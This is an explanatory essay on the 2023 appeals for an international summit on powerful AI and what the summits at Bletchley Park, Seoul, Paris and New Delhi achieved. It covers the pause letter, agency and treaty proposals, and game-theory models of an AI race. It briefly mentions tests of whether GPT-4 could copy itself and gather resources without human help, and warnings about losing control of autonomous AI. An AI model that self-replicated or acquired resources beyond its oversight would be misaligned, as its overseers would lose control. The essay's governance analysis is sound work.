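# The 2023 calls for an international summit on controlling powerful AI, and what the summits have achieved

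## What a summit can produce, and what "powerful AI" meant in 2023

In the spring of 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, politicians, scientists and company heads asked world leaders to meet and agree on how to control the most capable AI systems. The British government hosted the first meeting at Bletchley Park, in England, that November. South Korea, France and India have since hosted others, and Switzerland plans the next for June 2027. How much to expect of these summits depends on what leaders can do in two days that their officials could not do alone.

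### Summits, organisations and treaties

A summit is a meeting of heads of state or government, or of ministers on their behalf, to settle or launch something. The historian David Reynolds, in *The prime minister as world statesman*, credits Winston Churchill with coining the word in February 1950. For most of history rulers avoided such meetings. The journey was dangerous, a long trip to another ruler's court was a sign of inferiority, and from the sixteenth century professional diplomats increasingly did the work. Air travel made summits practical, in Reynolds's account, and weapons of mass destruction made them seem necessary. Leaders also like summits because they tend to believe they can break deadlocks that defeat their officials, and they expect some credit at home.

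A standing organisation, such as a United Nations agency, has members, a budget and permanent staff who carry on between meetings. A summit is a single meeting whose host largely decides the agenda and the guest list. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that after four meetings the AI summits still had informal structures, agendas driven by each host and an improvised secretariat. One advantage of this informality is that a host can bring in companies. Lucia Velasco argues in *The AI Summit Series* that the safety promises AI companies made at Seoul in 2024 could not have come out of a gathering built around states, such as the G7.

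A treaty negotiation is slower than a summit and aims for an agreement that is binding under international law on the states that ratify it. Negotiators draft a text, a conference adopts it (by a two-thirds vote, unless the states choose another rule), and governments then give their formal consent, often after their parliaments have approved. The 1969 convention that codifies the law of treaties, for example, did not enter into force until January 1980, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*.

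A summit usually produces a declaration that governments endorse politically but that does not legally bind them. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no legal obligation. A declaration can be binding, as with the 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong, which is a treaty, but none of the AI summits' declarations are. A non-binding declaration can still have "political or moral force", according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*.

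A summit can also produce other things, and Bletchley Park produced most of them. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that the countries present agreed a declaration and backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. This was a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise by a company or state that no law enforces. Britain presented its new AI Safety Institute and joined Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others in an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. South Korea and France were to host the next meetings, which gave officials a date to work towards. The summary is the host's description of its own event, and some of these results, such as Britain's institute, hardly needed a summit.

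Sometimes a summit produces neither a text nor money, only acquaintance between leaders and public attention. Those can have some value, though the evidence is not encouraging. Druckman and Wallensteen (2017), in *Summit Meetings*, distinguish a summit's instrumental function, solving a concrete problem, from its expressive one, showing a will to cooperate and telling officials to proceed. They collected all 103 meetings they could find between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014 and compared their frequency with that of armed conflicts. They found that conflicts prompted summits, but that the summits did not help manage them.

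Two rivals with nuclear weapons are a hard case, and counting meetings by the year cannot show the effect of a single important one. The same paper cites Agnes Simon's study of more than 2,000 summits involving American presidents, which found generally positive effects on economic relations. Leaders also don't always trust each other more after spending time together. At Camp David in 1978, the Israeli and Egyptian leaders came to dislike each other more, and President Carter had to negotiate with them separately.

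Some people close to the AI summits are more hopeful about what the attention can achieve. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the presence of heads of government gave safety teams inside AI companies more influence and pushed some countries to take AI governance more seriously. They drew partly on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, so this is to some degree an insiders' judgement.

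### What was new in spring 2023

ChatGPT gave the general public access to a capable AI system at the end of 2022. In March 2023 OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass, which placed it around the top tenth of test takers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored 213, around the bottom tenth. The report also acknowledges that GPT-4 invented facts and solved only 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition as well as safety. It listed "acceleration" among the risks it had examined. It had also let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the tests suggested that it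 probably could not yet do so.

Twelve Members of the European Parliament wrote in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023) that progress was "faster and more unpredictable than policy-makers around the world have anticipated". They were then working on the EU's AI Act, which regulated AI by its use, with strict rules for specific high-risk cases. But a system that can draft a contract, write code and tutor a child has no single use. The twelve used "very powerful" AI to mean general-purpose systems like this, which people can easily adapt to many tasks, but they gave no measurement for distinguishing a very powerful system from an ordinary one.

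By the autumn the British government was using the term "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Velasco applies it to any general-purpose system that roughly matches or exceeds the best available. The definition is relative, so it does not go out of date. But a promise about frontier AI covers different models every year, and somebody has to decide which ones are close enough to the best.

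By December 2026, the most capable AI models are far beyond GPT-4. They work as agents that often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), recounts that in September 2026 the head of the AI company Anthropic called for slower development of capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that several heads of rival companies voiced support.

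### Why it looked like an international problem

A model trained in California can reach Nairobi the same day, and so can a fraud or cyberattack built with it. Participants at Bletchley Park noted that developing countries with little access to the technology would still feel its effects. Very few firms were building the leading models. The seven that published safety policies for the summit (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were all American or American-owned. Most governments therefore had no direct control over the development of systems that would affect their citizens.

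The American government did have such a hold, but using it alone looked risky because China could take the lead if only the United States slowed down. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this case against a ban on superintelligence in 2025, pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion. Companies can reason the same way about each other.

This table illustrates the problem with two sides, A and B, which each choose to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

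| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions do not solve it, because a side that slows out of conscience gets 1 when the other races.

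An agreement has to change the payoffs. Suppose a side that races while the other slows loses *f* points if caught, and the chance of catching it is *q*. Cheating then yields 4 − *qf* points on average, against 3 for keeping the agreement, so it is the worse choice once *qf* is greater than 1. If the penalty is 2 points, the chance of detection has to be above one half. Verification, which means checking a partner's compliance without relying on its word, raises *q*.

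Even that may not be enough. With a penalty of 2 and a detection chance of three quarters, the 4 falls to 2.5. Mutual slowing is now stable, since neither side gains by leaving it. But mutual racing is stable too, because a side that slows alone still gets 1 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or a trust game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If A puts the chance that B will slow at *p*, slowing earns A 3*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing earns 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). A should slow only if *p* is above two thirds. This seems the most natural place for a summit to help, since meeting may change the leaders' estimates of *p*.

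Repetition can partly replace a penalty for cheating. Suppose the two sides face the original table repeatedly, each round counts for 80 per cent as much as the one before, and each side responds to cheating by racing permanently. A cheater who goes unnoticed for *k* rounds gets 4 in each of them and 2 in every round after that. This is worse than a steady 3 if 0.8 to the power *k* is greater than one half, which is true for three rounds but not for four, so deterrence depends heavily on how long cheating can stay secret.

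Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in a much richer model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of play. Among these, only racing is possible when the danger is low, both racing and restraint are possible in a middle range, and only restraint is possible when the danger is high. Restraint becomes harder the longer firms can hide their internal progress. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but if risk rises in proportion to the gap, racing remains possible even when safety research is nearly as fast as development.

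Whether the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the parties believe about the danger. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both act unsafely do better in a single round (2 each) than two who both act safely (1 each). With those payoffs and no risk of disaster, the players would gain nothing by agreeing to act safely. Over the whole race, mutual safety is the better outcome only if the maximum risk that a player can build up exceeds about 13 per cent.

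*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with a model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and varies how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be. If the states expect little harm, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they expect more, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, and if they expect more still, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a pause looks limited at present. The 15 per cent figure is their judgement, drawn from surveys of AI researchers, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for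 such a pause.

The original table can show the same shift if both sides become convinced that one racer brings everybody an expected loss of 2 points, and two racers a loss of 4. Racing against a side that slows then yields 2, which is less than the 3 from slowing too. Racing against a racer yields −2, which is worse than the −1 from slowing. Each side does better by slowing whatever the other does, even without penalties or trust. This holds only because the second racer adds so much danger. If one racer were enough to bring the full loss, a side whose rival was already racing would still do better to race. A shared scientific assessment could therefore matter more than it seems to, if governments believe it.

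### The AI summits in order

The dates for Seoul and Paris come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The broadcaster NDTV reported the dates for Geneva, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) names the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028.

| Date | Place | Summit |
|---|---|---|
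| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea | AI Seoul Summit |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris, France | AI Action Summit |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi, India | AI Impact Summit |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva, Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit |
| 2028 (planned) | United Arab Emirates | AI summit |

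## The appeals of 2023: who asked for what

On 17 April 2023, about a month after the release of GPT-4, twelve Members of the European Parliament called for a world summit. Two of them, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, were steering the AI Act through Parliament, eight were negotiating it for their political groups, and the other two were responsible for the opinions of other committees. The twelve came from five groups, ranging from the Greens to the conservative ECR. They could write law for the European market but had no power to convene world leaders, so they had to ask people who did.

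Europe was already struggling with ChatGPT. The technology news site TNW reported that France, Spain and Italy had opened investigations into it over data privacy and that Italy had temporarily banned it. The AI Act had been in draft for almost two years.

### The letter of 17 April, clause by clause

The first of the letter's five clauses was the only one the signers could carry out themselves. They promised to write rules within the AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

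The twelve asked Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and Joe Biden, then president of the United States, to convene a high-level global summit to agree on "a preliminary set of governing principles" for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They did not say when the summit should take place, who should attend or whether the principles should be binding. The word "preliminary" suggests that they expected laws to follow.

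They also asked the heads of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum in which European and American officials coordinate policy, to agree on a preliminary agenda for the summit at their next meeting. They insisted on a role for the European Parliament and the US Congress, since legislators would have to turn any principles into regulation. The summit would be global, but the EU and the US would convene it and set its agenda.

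In the fourth clause, the twelve asked different things of different countries. Democratic countries should "reflect on potential systems of governance", oversight and support for very powerful AI. Others, "including non-democratic ones", should "exercise restraint and responsibility" in pursuing it. China was the obvious addressee, though the clause does not name it. In terms of the previous section's racing game, the twelve were in effect asking B to slow down while A thought about rules, and it is hard to see why Beijing would have agreed. *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023), a Reuters report published in The Hindu, described both requests as if they applied to every country, which made the letter sound more even-handed than it was.

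Under the last clause, companies and laboratories should feel "an ever-increasing sense of responsibility", work much harder on safety, talk more openly with regulators and keep control over the AI they are building. These are reasonable wishes, but they came with no number or deadline, so nobody could later show that a company had ignored them.

Von der Leyen's spokesperson did not immediately reply to Reuters. The British government, which the twelve had not asked, eventually offered to host a summit.

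### A pause that few of its supporters expected

The twelve were partly responding to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, checked by independent auditors, so that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

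The letter also lists longer-term measures, including dedicated regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It contains no request for a summit, an international agency or a treaty. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

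"More powerful than GPT-4" was hard to define. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the computation in a training run as a proxy for power and pausing runs above some threshold. But OpenAI was secretive about GPT-4, so outsiders could only guess what that threshold would be.

The twelve parliamentarians shared "some of the concerns" in the pause letter but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements", without saying which. They endorsed what they called its core message, the need for "significant political attention". That is a generous reading, because the letter's sentence in bold type is stronger: developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The twelve shared the letter's urgency but left out this condition.

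For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, signed to draw attention to the risks and thought that regulators, rather than signatures, would make the difference. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious.

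The sample is small, and people who agree to an interview may not be typical of those who signed the letter. Still, the interviews are a good reason to read the 27,565 signatures as a measure of worry about the speed of AI development, and only loosely as support for stopping it.

### An inspectorate for AI

In April the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, called for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI" in an essay for The Economist, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. The essay cited dangers from misinformation to the design of new toxins. The agency would need support from governments, large technology companies, non-profits, universities and society at large.

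According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, the two complained that countries had passed 37 regulations mentioning AI in a year with little coordination. They offered as models the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has the right to inspect nuclear sites, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which advises states. The choice matters because a government might accept advice but refuse inspectors.

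The proposal reached the US Senate on 16 May. In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him before the hearing that he liked the idea. Marcus told Altman to say so to the senators, but never expected that he would. At the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin asked how such an agency could get authority over companies everywhere (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Marcus replied that this was probably "over my pay grade", but argued that companies would gain too, because otherwise they might have to train a separate, expensive model for each of some 190 countries.

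Altman then supported the idea too, though he admitted that it sounded naive. He cited the IAEA as a precedent and said that the United States should act first and could set standards for others through its power over chips and AI companies. He also proposed that an American or global agency license the most powerful systems, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported.

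Six days later Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a fuller version, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt these measures voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then implement them. The leading developers would also coordinate, either by joining a project run by major governments or by agreeing to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability.

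The pause letter had quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computation, and had replied, "That point is now." Two months later, OpenAI's leaders were willing to discuss limiting the speed of development but not halting it. They argued that stopping altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

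### One sentence in May, and the route through the United Nations

The year's most famous appeal was also the least detailed, a single sentence published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Meta's leaders did not sign.

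DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the signers had not specified the risks, the remedies or who should be responsible. The organisers wanted instead to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the worst risks seriously, which has some value when cooperation depends on trust. The timing was also apt, since DW reported that the release coincided with a meeting in Sweden of the Trade and Technology Council, the forum that the twelve parliamentarians had wanted to draft a summit agenda.

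At about the same time, the Elders, a group of former presidents and senior officials chaired by Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, proposed a specific procedure. They wanted one or more countries to request, through the UN General Assembly, that the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. Any UN member could have taken this up immediately. The model would again be the IAEA, together with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Zedillo recounts in *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul* that the group made the appeal in a statement at the end of that meeting.

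UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters on 12 June that he would be "favourable to the idea" of an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one, according to The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*.

Guterres returned to the idea on 18 July, when Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. He warned that AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material because it crosses borders almost without trace and private companies lead its development.

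His most specific request was for states to finish negotiations by 2026 on a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

### The letters of October

By autumn the British summit had a date, and the scientists wrote with it in mind. TNW's *'We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,' warn top academics* (2023) reported that 24 researchers from several countries, including China, published a short paper on 24 October. In that paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical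 use.

The researchers wanted regulators to require companies to register models, report incidents and provide access to advanced systems before release. They said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to pause it if worrying abilities appeared. Until such laws existed, they wanted companies to publish "if-then commitments" stating which safety measure they would take if they found a particular dangerous ability in a model. These commitments would be independently scrutinized.

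A week later, on the eve of the summit, Chinese and Western scientists issued a statement from a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. It appeared in English and Chinese in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Six of the nineteen signers, including Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, had also co-written the paper of 24 October. The signers asked developers for the same third of research spending.

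The Ditchley group went further on two points. It wanted governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold, including copies of open-source models. It also wanted them to define red lines, with operators of any system that crossed one having to shut down every copy at once. Internationally, the group asked only for a "coordination process".

Another October letter was entirely about a treaty. Its signers, who again included Bengio, wanted an international ceiling on the computation that anyone may use to train a model. The ceiling would fall over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. They also proposed a commission to monitor compliance, a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN (the European particle physics centre), and shared access to models whose abilities are within safe limits, so that fewer parties would feel they had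 to race. In the press release, Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, they urged governments to take up the treaty as the summit approached.

On the opening day of the Bletchley summit, 22 former foreign ministers in the Aspen Ministers Forum (2023) also called for rapid international cooperation, while admitting that they were not experts on AI.

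### Ten appeals, one request for a summit

| Main demand | Who, and when in 2023 | Addressee | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meeting and principles | Members of the European Parliament, 17 April | Von der Leyen and Biden | A global summit to agree on preliminary principles |
| A pause | Future of Life Institute, 22 March | AI labs, failing them governments | At least six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 |
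| An agency | Marcus and Reuel, April | Governments, companies, civil society | A neutral, non-profit international agency |
| An agency | OpenAI, 22 May | Nobody in particular | An inspectorate for projects above a threshold |
| An agency | Guterres, June and July | UN member states | A new UN entity, with three possible models |
| A treaty creating an agency | The Elders, about the end of May | Any UN member state | A draft from the International Law Commission |
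| A treaty | Signers of the treaty letter, October | All governments | A falling ceiling on training computation, with a monitoring commission |
| National rules and spending | Bengio and colleagues, 24 October | Companies and governments | A third of research budgets for safety, licensing, if-then commitments |
| National rules and spending | Ditchley scientists, 31 October | Developers and governments | Registration, red lines, a third of research budgets for safety |
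| Attention | Center for AI Safety, 30 May | Nobody in particular | Treat extinction risk as a global priority |

Only the twelve parliamentarians made a summit their main demand. Most of the others wanted a different remedy, and they linked it to the summit once Britain announced one. The parliamentarians wanted Europe and America to use a summit to lead the world towards principles for powerful AI. The treaty campaigners hoped Britain's summit would open talks on a binding agreement. Guterres supported the British meeting provided that "serious work" came first, but he described the UN's own Summit of the Future, due in 2024, as the ideal place for many of the decisions. Every member state would have a seat there, whereas the parliamentarians' plan of 17 April had Europe and America leading.

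The lists of signatories do little to distinguish these wishes. Bengio signed five of the ten appeals: the pause letter, the one-sentence statement, the treaty letter and both October texts by scientists. Someone worried enough may consistently support any remedy on offer, but a host government could read the same names as support for a treaty, for national licensing or simply for holding a meeting.

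### The objections, and the replies

Many people thought the appeals were alarmist. Taylor (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,370 people, including business founders and academics, had signed a counter-letter in July rejecting the idea that "evil robot overlords" would destroy humanity. Others accused the pause campaign of feeding hype about AI. The Future of Life Institute conceded that it might be wrong about machines matching humans at almost any task, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It added that less capable systems could also be dangerous. In 2022, researchers had shown that a drug-discovery model could generate new biochemical weapons.

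The people who raised the alarm in 2023 claimed that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, which looks modest compared with what the models of late 2026 can do. These improvements in capability do not by themselves show whether humanity will lose control of such systems.

A second complaint was that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm already happening. Guterres took the extinction warnings seriously, but he insisted that generative AI "must not distract us" from the damage done by online hate and lies (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). Marcus, who favoured global governance, worried in October that the coming summit was concentrating on future machines when criminals could already misuse existing ones.

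Bengio and colleagues replied that this was "not a question of either/or", because present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions. That seems right for much of regulation, because an audit or an incident report can help with both. It is less convincing for a summit, where leaders have only two days and discussing runaway AI leaves less time for disinformation.

Some also questioned the companies' motives. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the one-sentence statement was a marketing ploy. Durbin had already said at the Senate hearing that it was strange to hear large companies plead for regulation, and he summed up their plea as "stop me before I innovate again". IBM's representative answered that customers had to trust the technology and that her company had wanted targeted rules for years.

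This worry is usually about regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. Marcus feared this even though he had sat three feet from Altman in the Senate and thought him at least partly sincere. He thought Altman's sincerity mattered little, because Microsoft reportedly had access to OpenAI's models and could race ahead whatever Altman felt. He thought it mattered more whether governments would stand up to the companies and include independent scientists in the discussions.

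OpenAI's proposal doesn't fit the simple version of the charge well. OpenAI wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below the threshold from licences and audits, which would protect small rivals. But the exemption would also have covered OpenAI's own products at the time, since Altman and his colleagues thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. Altman had also threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act, as DW reported, before partly retracting the threat. OpenAI seems to have welcomed strict rules on future systems while resisting rules on present ones. That position could come from a sincere fear of superintelligence or from a commercial interest in selling a chatbot.

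The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warned that a powerful authority could monitor how people used AI and punish uses it had not approved. OpenAI's leaders partly addressed this concern in their proposal by saying the agency should stick to existential risk and let individual countries decide what an AI may say.

Critics of the pause argued that it would let other countries catch up. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system. But the institute also admitted that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months to put in place, and a pause that long might have given a rival time to catch up.

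### Requests precise enough to check

Nobody can test whether companies felt more responsible or whether extinction became a priority. These requests are more definite:

1. World leaders hold a global summit and agree on governing principles for very powerful AI (the twelve parliamentarians).
2. The final AI Act contains specific rules for foundation models (the same twelve).
3. All leading labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, or governments make them stop (the pause letter).
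4. States create an international agency that can inspect and audit AI projects above a threshold (OpenAI).
5. The General Assembly asks the International Law Commission to draft a treaty establishing an AI safety agency (The Elders).
6. States ratify a treaty that caps the computation used in training (the treaty letter).
7. States finish negotiating a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons without human control by 2026 (Guterres).
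8. Developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety (both October texts by scientists). Checking this would require published accounts and an agreed definition of safety research.
9. Major AI companies publish detailed if-then commitments, and independent experts examine them (*Managing AI Risks*).
10. Governments require the registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies (the Ditchley scientists).

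## Choosing the form of agreement: from shared science to a treaty with inspections

The 2023 calls ranged from holding a meeting to creating a global inspectorate, so a government that hosts a summit has to decide what kind of agreement it wants. A demanding agreement could do more about the race between developers, but gives more governments a reason to stay away.

Two papers set out many of the options while Britain was preparing its summit. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies: a scientific commission, an organisation that sets standards and perhaps checks compliance, a partnership that spreads access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) detailed one design, in which an international organisation would certify countries.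 Staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-wrote the first paper and staff of Microsoft co-wrote the second, so companies that would face the rules helped design them.

The table runs from the least to the most demanding form. "Effect on the race" refers to the racing game in the first section.

| Form | Who must agree | Effect on the race | Cost to the parties | How a breach would show | AI example |
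|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scientific assessment | Governments and the scientists they nominate | May change how dangerous each side thinks racing is | Little money, some control over the message | There is no promise to break | The report led by Yoshua Bengio |
| Declaration of principles | Every government present | Signals goodwill, leaves the payoffs alone | Almost nothing | Rarely, because the wording is vague | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
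| Company promises to governments | The companies | Puts a company's reputation at stake | Testing and publication | Missing or empty documents, if somebody looks | Seoul commitments, 2024 |
| Common testing methods | Testing bodies and developers | Lets rivals compare evidence of danger | Access to unreleased models | Results that others cannot reproduce | Tests by AI safety institutes |
| Crisis channel | Two rivals | Reduces false alarms, hardly affects the race | Very little | An unanswered call | US-Chinese government talks on AI |
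| Standards for market access | States with large markets | Adds a penalty, the loss of customers | Compliance work, trade disputes | A failed audit or a lost certificate | The EU's AI Act |
| Joint research on the model of CERN | States that pay, companies that share models | Speeds up safety research, may make losing the race less costly | Large budgets, scarce researchers, some secrets | Members hold back money, staff or models | None on that scale |
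| Binding treaty | States that ratify | Adds a legal and diplomatic price for cheating | Parliamentary approval, new laws | National reports, complaints by other parties | Council of Europe convention, not in force |
| Treaty with licensing and inspection | At least the United States, China and the chip-making countries | Raises the chance of catching a cheat | Inspectors in data centres, slower development | Missing chips, failed checks, refused access | Drafts only |

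The order is only a rough guide to difficulty. A company can keep a promise its government never made, and two rivals can open a crisis line even if they disagree on most other issues.

### Shared science and shared laboratories

A scientific assessment requires little from governments, but it could still ease the race by changing what both sides believe about the danger. Ho and colleagues took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one model. The panel's latest assessment at the time had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Governments review its key documents line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later.

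AI had no comparable body of research in 2023, and the field changes much faster than the climate does. Ho and colleagues also worried that governments would try to steer the experts they nominated. They concluded that a commission seeking broad political representation might fail to build a consensus, and that a smaller, less official panel might serve better.

Shared testing methods would give such a panel more reliable evidence. If an American and a Chinese institute run the same test on the same model and get the same result, neither has to trust the other's judgement. But the models worth testing are often unreleased, so their owners have to give the testers access.

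A further step would be to do the research jointly, and the usual model for this is CERN, the particle physics centre. An AI version would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. Ho and colleagues saw two practical problems. Companies might not share their models, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories building the dangerous systems.

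A deeper weakness of the analogy is that members of an AI project would be sharing the technology they compete over. CERN's members give up little by sharing, because no government expects a better understanding of particle physics to give another country a military or commercial advantage.

Some proposals would have a joint body build or buy frontier systems as well as study their safety. Ho and colleagues thought that a neutral coalition with strong AI might make falling behind less dangerous. In the original game, a side that slows while the other races gets a payoff of 1. If coalition membership raised that to more than 2, slowing would become the better reply to racing, although racing against a side that slows would still yield 4 instead of 3. But a broad coalition would also spread a dangerous technology to many countries.

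### Breadth, speed and membership

Agreements with many members tend to be vague. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe welcomed the global reach of the Council's draft AI treaty but observed that the text "often contains very general and abstract provisions" because the drafters had to accommodate diverse legal and political traditions. Ho and colleagues suggested a broad membership where a lasting consensus matters, and a small group of states with frontier developers where a risk is urgent.

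Legally binding agreements take time. Officials began work on the Council of Europe's treaty in 2019 and opened it for signature in 2024, but it had still not entered into force in late 2026. The companies made their promises at Seoul only about six months after the Bletchley Park meeting. Trager and colleagues proposed a middle course, in which a global summit would set milestones and states would agree on the structure of a new organisation within six months, leaving the technical standards for later. None of the four AI summits held so far has created such an organisation. The idea still seems sound, since a treaty can establish who decides and how, and leave the numbers to a technical body that can revise them every year.

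Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries for the quality of their AI oversight, without inspecting companies or projects. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Similarly, in aviation, states can refuse flights from countries that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified.

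Punishing a rule-breaker usually requires states to act together, and each would rather leave the unpleasant work to the others. Trager and colleagues would make the import ban a condition of certification, so states would instead have to act together to spare a violator. The penalty *f* in the game would then be more or less automatic.

This would also let a small group start and grow, because outsiders would want access to its markets. There are good reasons to doubt that it would work as well as it does in aviation:

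- An aircraft from an uncertified country is easy to spot at an airport, but a pump that engineers designed with an uncertified model looks like any other pump.
- A country with a huge home market, such as China, might accept exclusion if it thought AI would decide the balance of power.
- The plan covers only civilian AI, which leaves out systems built under direct state authority for armies and intelligence services.
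- Ho and colleagues warned that a club decides more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

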